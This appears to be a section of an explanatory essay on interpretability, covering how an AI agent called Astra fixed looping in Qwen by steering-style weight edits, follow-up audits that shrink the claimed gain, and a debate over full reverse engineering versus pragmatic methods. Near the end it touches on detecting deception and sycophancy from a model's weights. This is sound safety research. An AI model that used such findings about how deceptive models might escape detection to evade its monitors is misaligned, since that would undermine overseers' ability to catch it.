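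Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one in each pair reasoning productively and the other going in circles. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text and took the difference, which gave a direction u that goes with looping. It then edited the last matrix of the MLP in two layers. If w is a column of that matrix, which is what one neuron writes to the residual stream, the edit replaces it with

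w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the neuron stops writing along u. With α = 6, it writes five times as much in the opposite direction. If u is (1, 0) and w is (0.2, 0.7), for instance, the new column is (0, 0.7) for α = 1 and (−1, 0.7) for α = 6. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |
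| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| The 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u, α = 6 | 55% |

The last version became the final edit. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. Barry notes that finding u took only 15 minutes. Choosing which columns to change and by how much took about 8 hours. Barry then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to make that choice in a couple of minutes. The resulting edit did as well as Astra's while changing an eighth as many weights.

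### What the edit improved

The edit mainly stopped the looping. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the model also got much better at following instructions, which has little to do with mathematics. Takehi and colleagues tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and its best score was 7.7%, up from 6.8%. Maier calls this a fair control but notes that there was only one attempt for each allowed number of model runs. With 25 batches instead of 50, Qwen reached only 14.1%.

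A user can avoid most of the looping without editing any weights, by switching off the written reasoning. Syed measured the original and edited models in this mode as well:

| Settings | Original Qwen | Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, 32,768 tokens (Takehi and colleagues) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Reasoning on, 4,096 tokens (Syed) | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Reasoning off (Syed) | 41.0% | 37.2% |

Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit in which the researcher Carlos Toledo got 44% from the original model with reasoning off and other settings its maker recommends. Against that baseline, the gain is about 4 percentage points instead of 40. In Syed's own run with the long limit, the edited model got 52.1% even when only finished answers counted, 11 points above the original with reasoning off. So the edit does seem to make the reasoning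 useful, using about 22,000 tokens per answer, but it does not improve mathematical ability sixfold.

ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego identify the edit as activation steering, an established technique in which researchers push a model's activations along a chosen direction. Goedecke had made a similar point and described how a competent human researcher would have found the same fix. Astra's use of the short invented texts was unusually good, though. ZhiW found that they gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's own looping answers did.

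### Why an edit shows less than a rewrite

An edit leaves nearly all of the trained network in place, so the person making it doesn't need to know what the network does. Astra's edit works whether or not anyone can explain how Qwen solves an equation. A rewritten part has to do everything the original did, so gaps in its author's understanding can show up as errors.

Very different edits can also have the same effect. Syed used an optimiser to change as few as 140 weights, and the model scored 39.0% with only 4,096 tokens. These edits are mostly in the first three layers, far from Astra's, and push the residual stream in a direction nearly unrelated to Astra's. When Syed let the optimiser change 139,750 weights at random positions, about as many as Astra changed, the model scored 43.4%. If changing weights at random positions also works, then fixing the loops by changing particular weights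 is weak evidence that those weights caused them.

Syed found that the edited neurons' activity along Astra's direction was 40% to 56% stronger in looping text than in answers that finished, but this does not explain why the loops start. In Syed's tests, the original model was nearly always ready to stop at the points where an edited model had finished its reasoning, but it seldom reached such a point by itself.

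Syed also carried out a small replacement test on one of these edits, which changed 4,096 weights. The edited weights read from channels whose values hardly vary, so the edit should amount to adding a fixed vector in each of three layers. Syed calculated the three vectors and added them to the original model instead of the edit. The recovery formula gives three different scores for this, with the edited model as the target and the unedited one as the baseline:

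| What is compared | Unedited | Three vectors | Trained edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 96 problems | 11.5% | 45.8% | 42.7% | 1.10 |
| Difference from the edited model's predictions | 0.108 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Finished answers, out of 96 problems | 1 | 57 | 69 | 0.82 |

The explanation is good, but it misses part of how the edit gets the model to finish, which would not have been apparent from the accuracy figure alone. This wasn't a clean-room test, because Syed calculated the vectors from the trained edit. Still, it shows that researchers can apply the logic of the test to a small, well-chosen part of a real language model.

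### Is full reverse engineering the right goal?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole networks. Gao and colleagues still think the field should aim for complete reverse engineering. Their best argument is the nested list example, where they could predict how the model would fail from its mechanism. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs somebody thinks to try, and people also want to know what the model does with the rest. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same patterns in larger models. They admit that capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description.

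Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered modular addition, later turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why their team turned instead to specific safety problems, with tasks that measure progress. Their strongest reason is that researchers without such tasks can easily fool themselves. The team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, then found that a much simpler classifier was better at detecting harmful requests. On this view, a high recovery score would be worth having only if it helped with a practical task.

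The Qwen edit supports the pragmatic side, since one direction and a few practice problems were enough to fix a serious fault. But that fault was easy to detect by counting how many answers hit the token limit, and someone looking for deception would not have such a simple measure.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little because large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what a model with terabytes of weights does. They would rather study such systems from the top down, through overall patterns in their activations. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's compression argument, and results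 on language models so far are mostly consistent with it, since the parts that people can describe completely do things like closing a quotation mark.

The argument is weaker against a more modest programme. No one person has to understand the whole explanation if language models can help write and check it, and Gao and colleagues expect to need such automation. They also suggest training a sparse counterpart of a large model only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Current results suggest that this would be hard too. When Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to tell from the weights which of two Gemma models was sycophantic, it failed in all four attempts. Once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right model in all three pairs, but random guessing would do that one time in eight.
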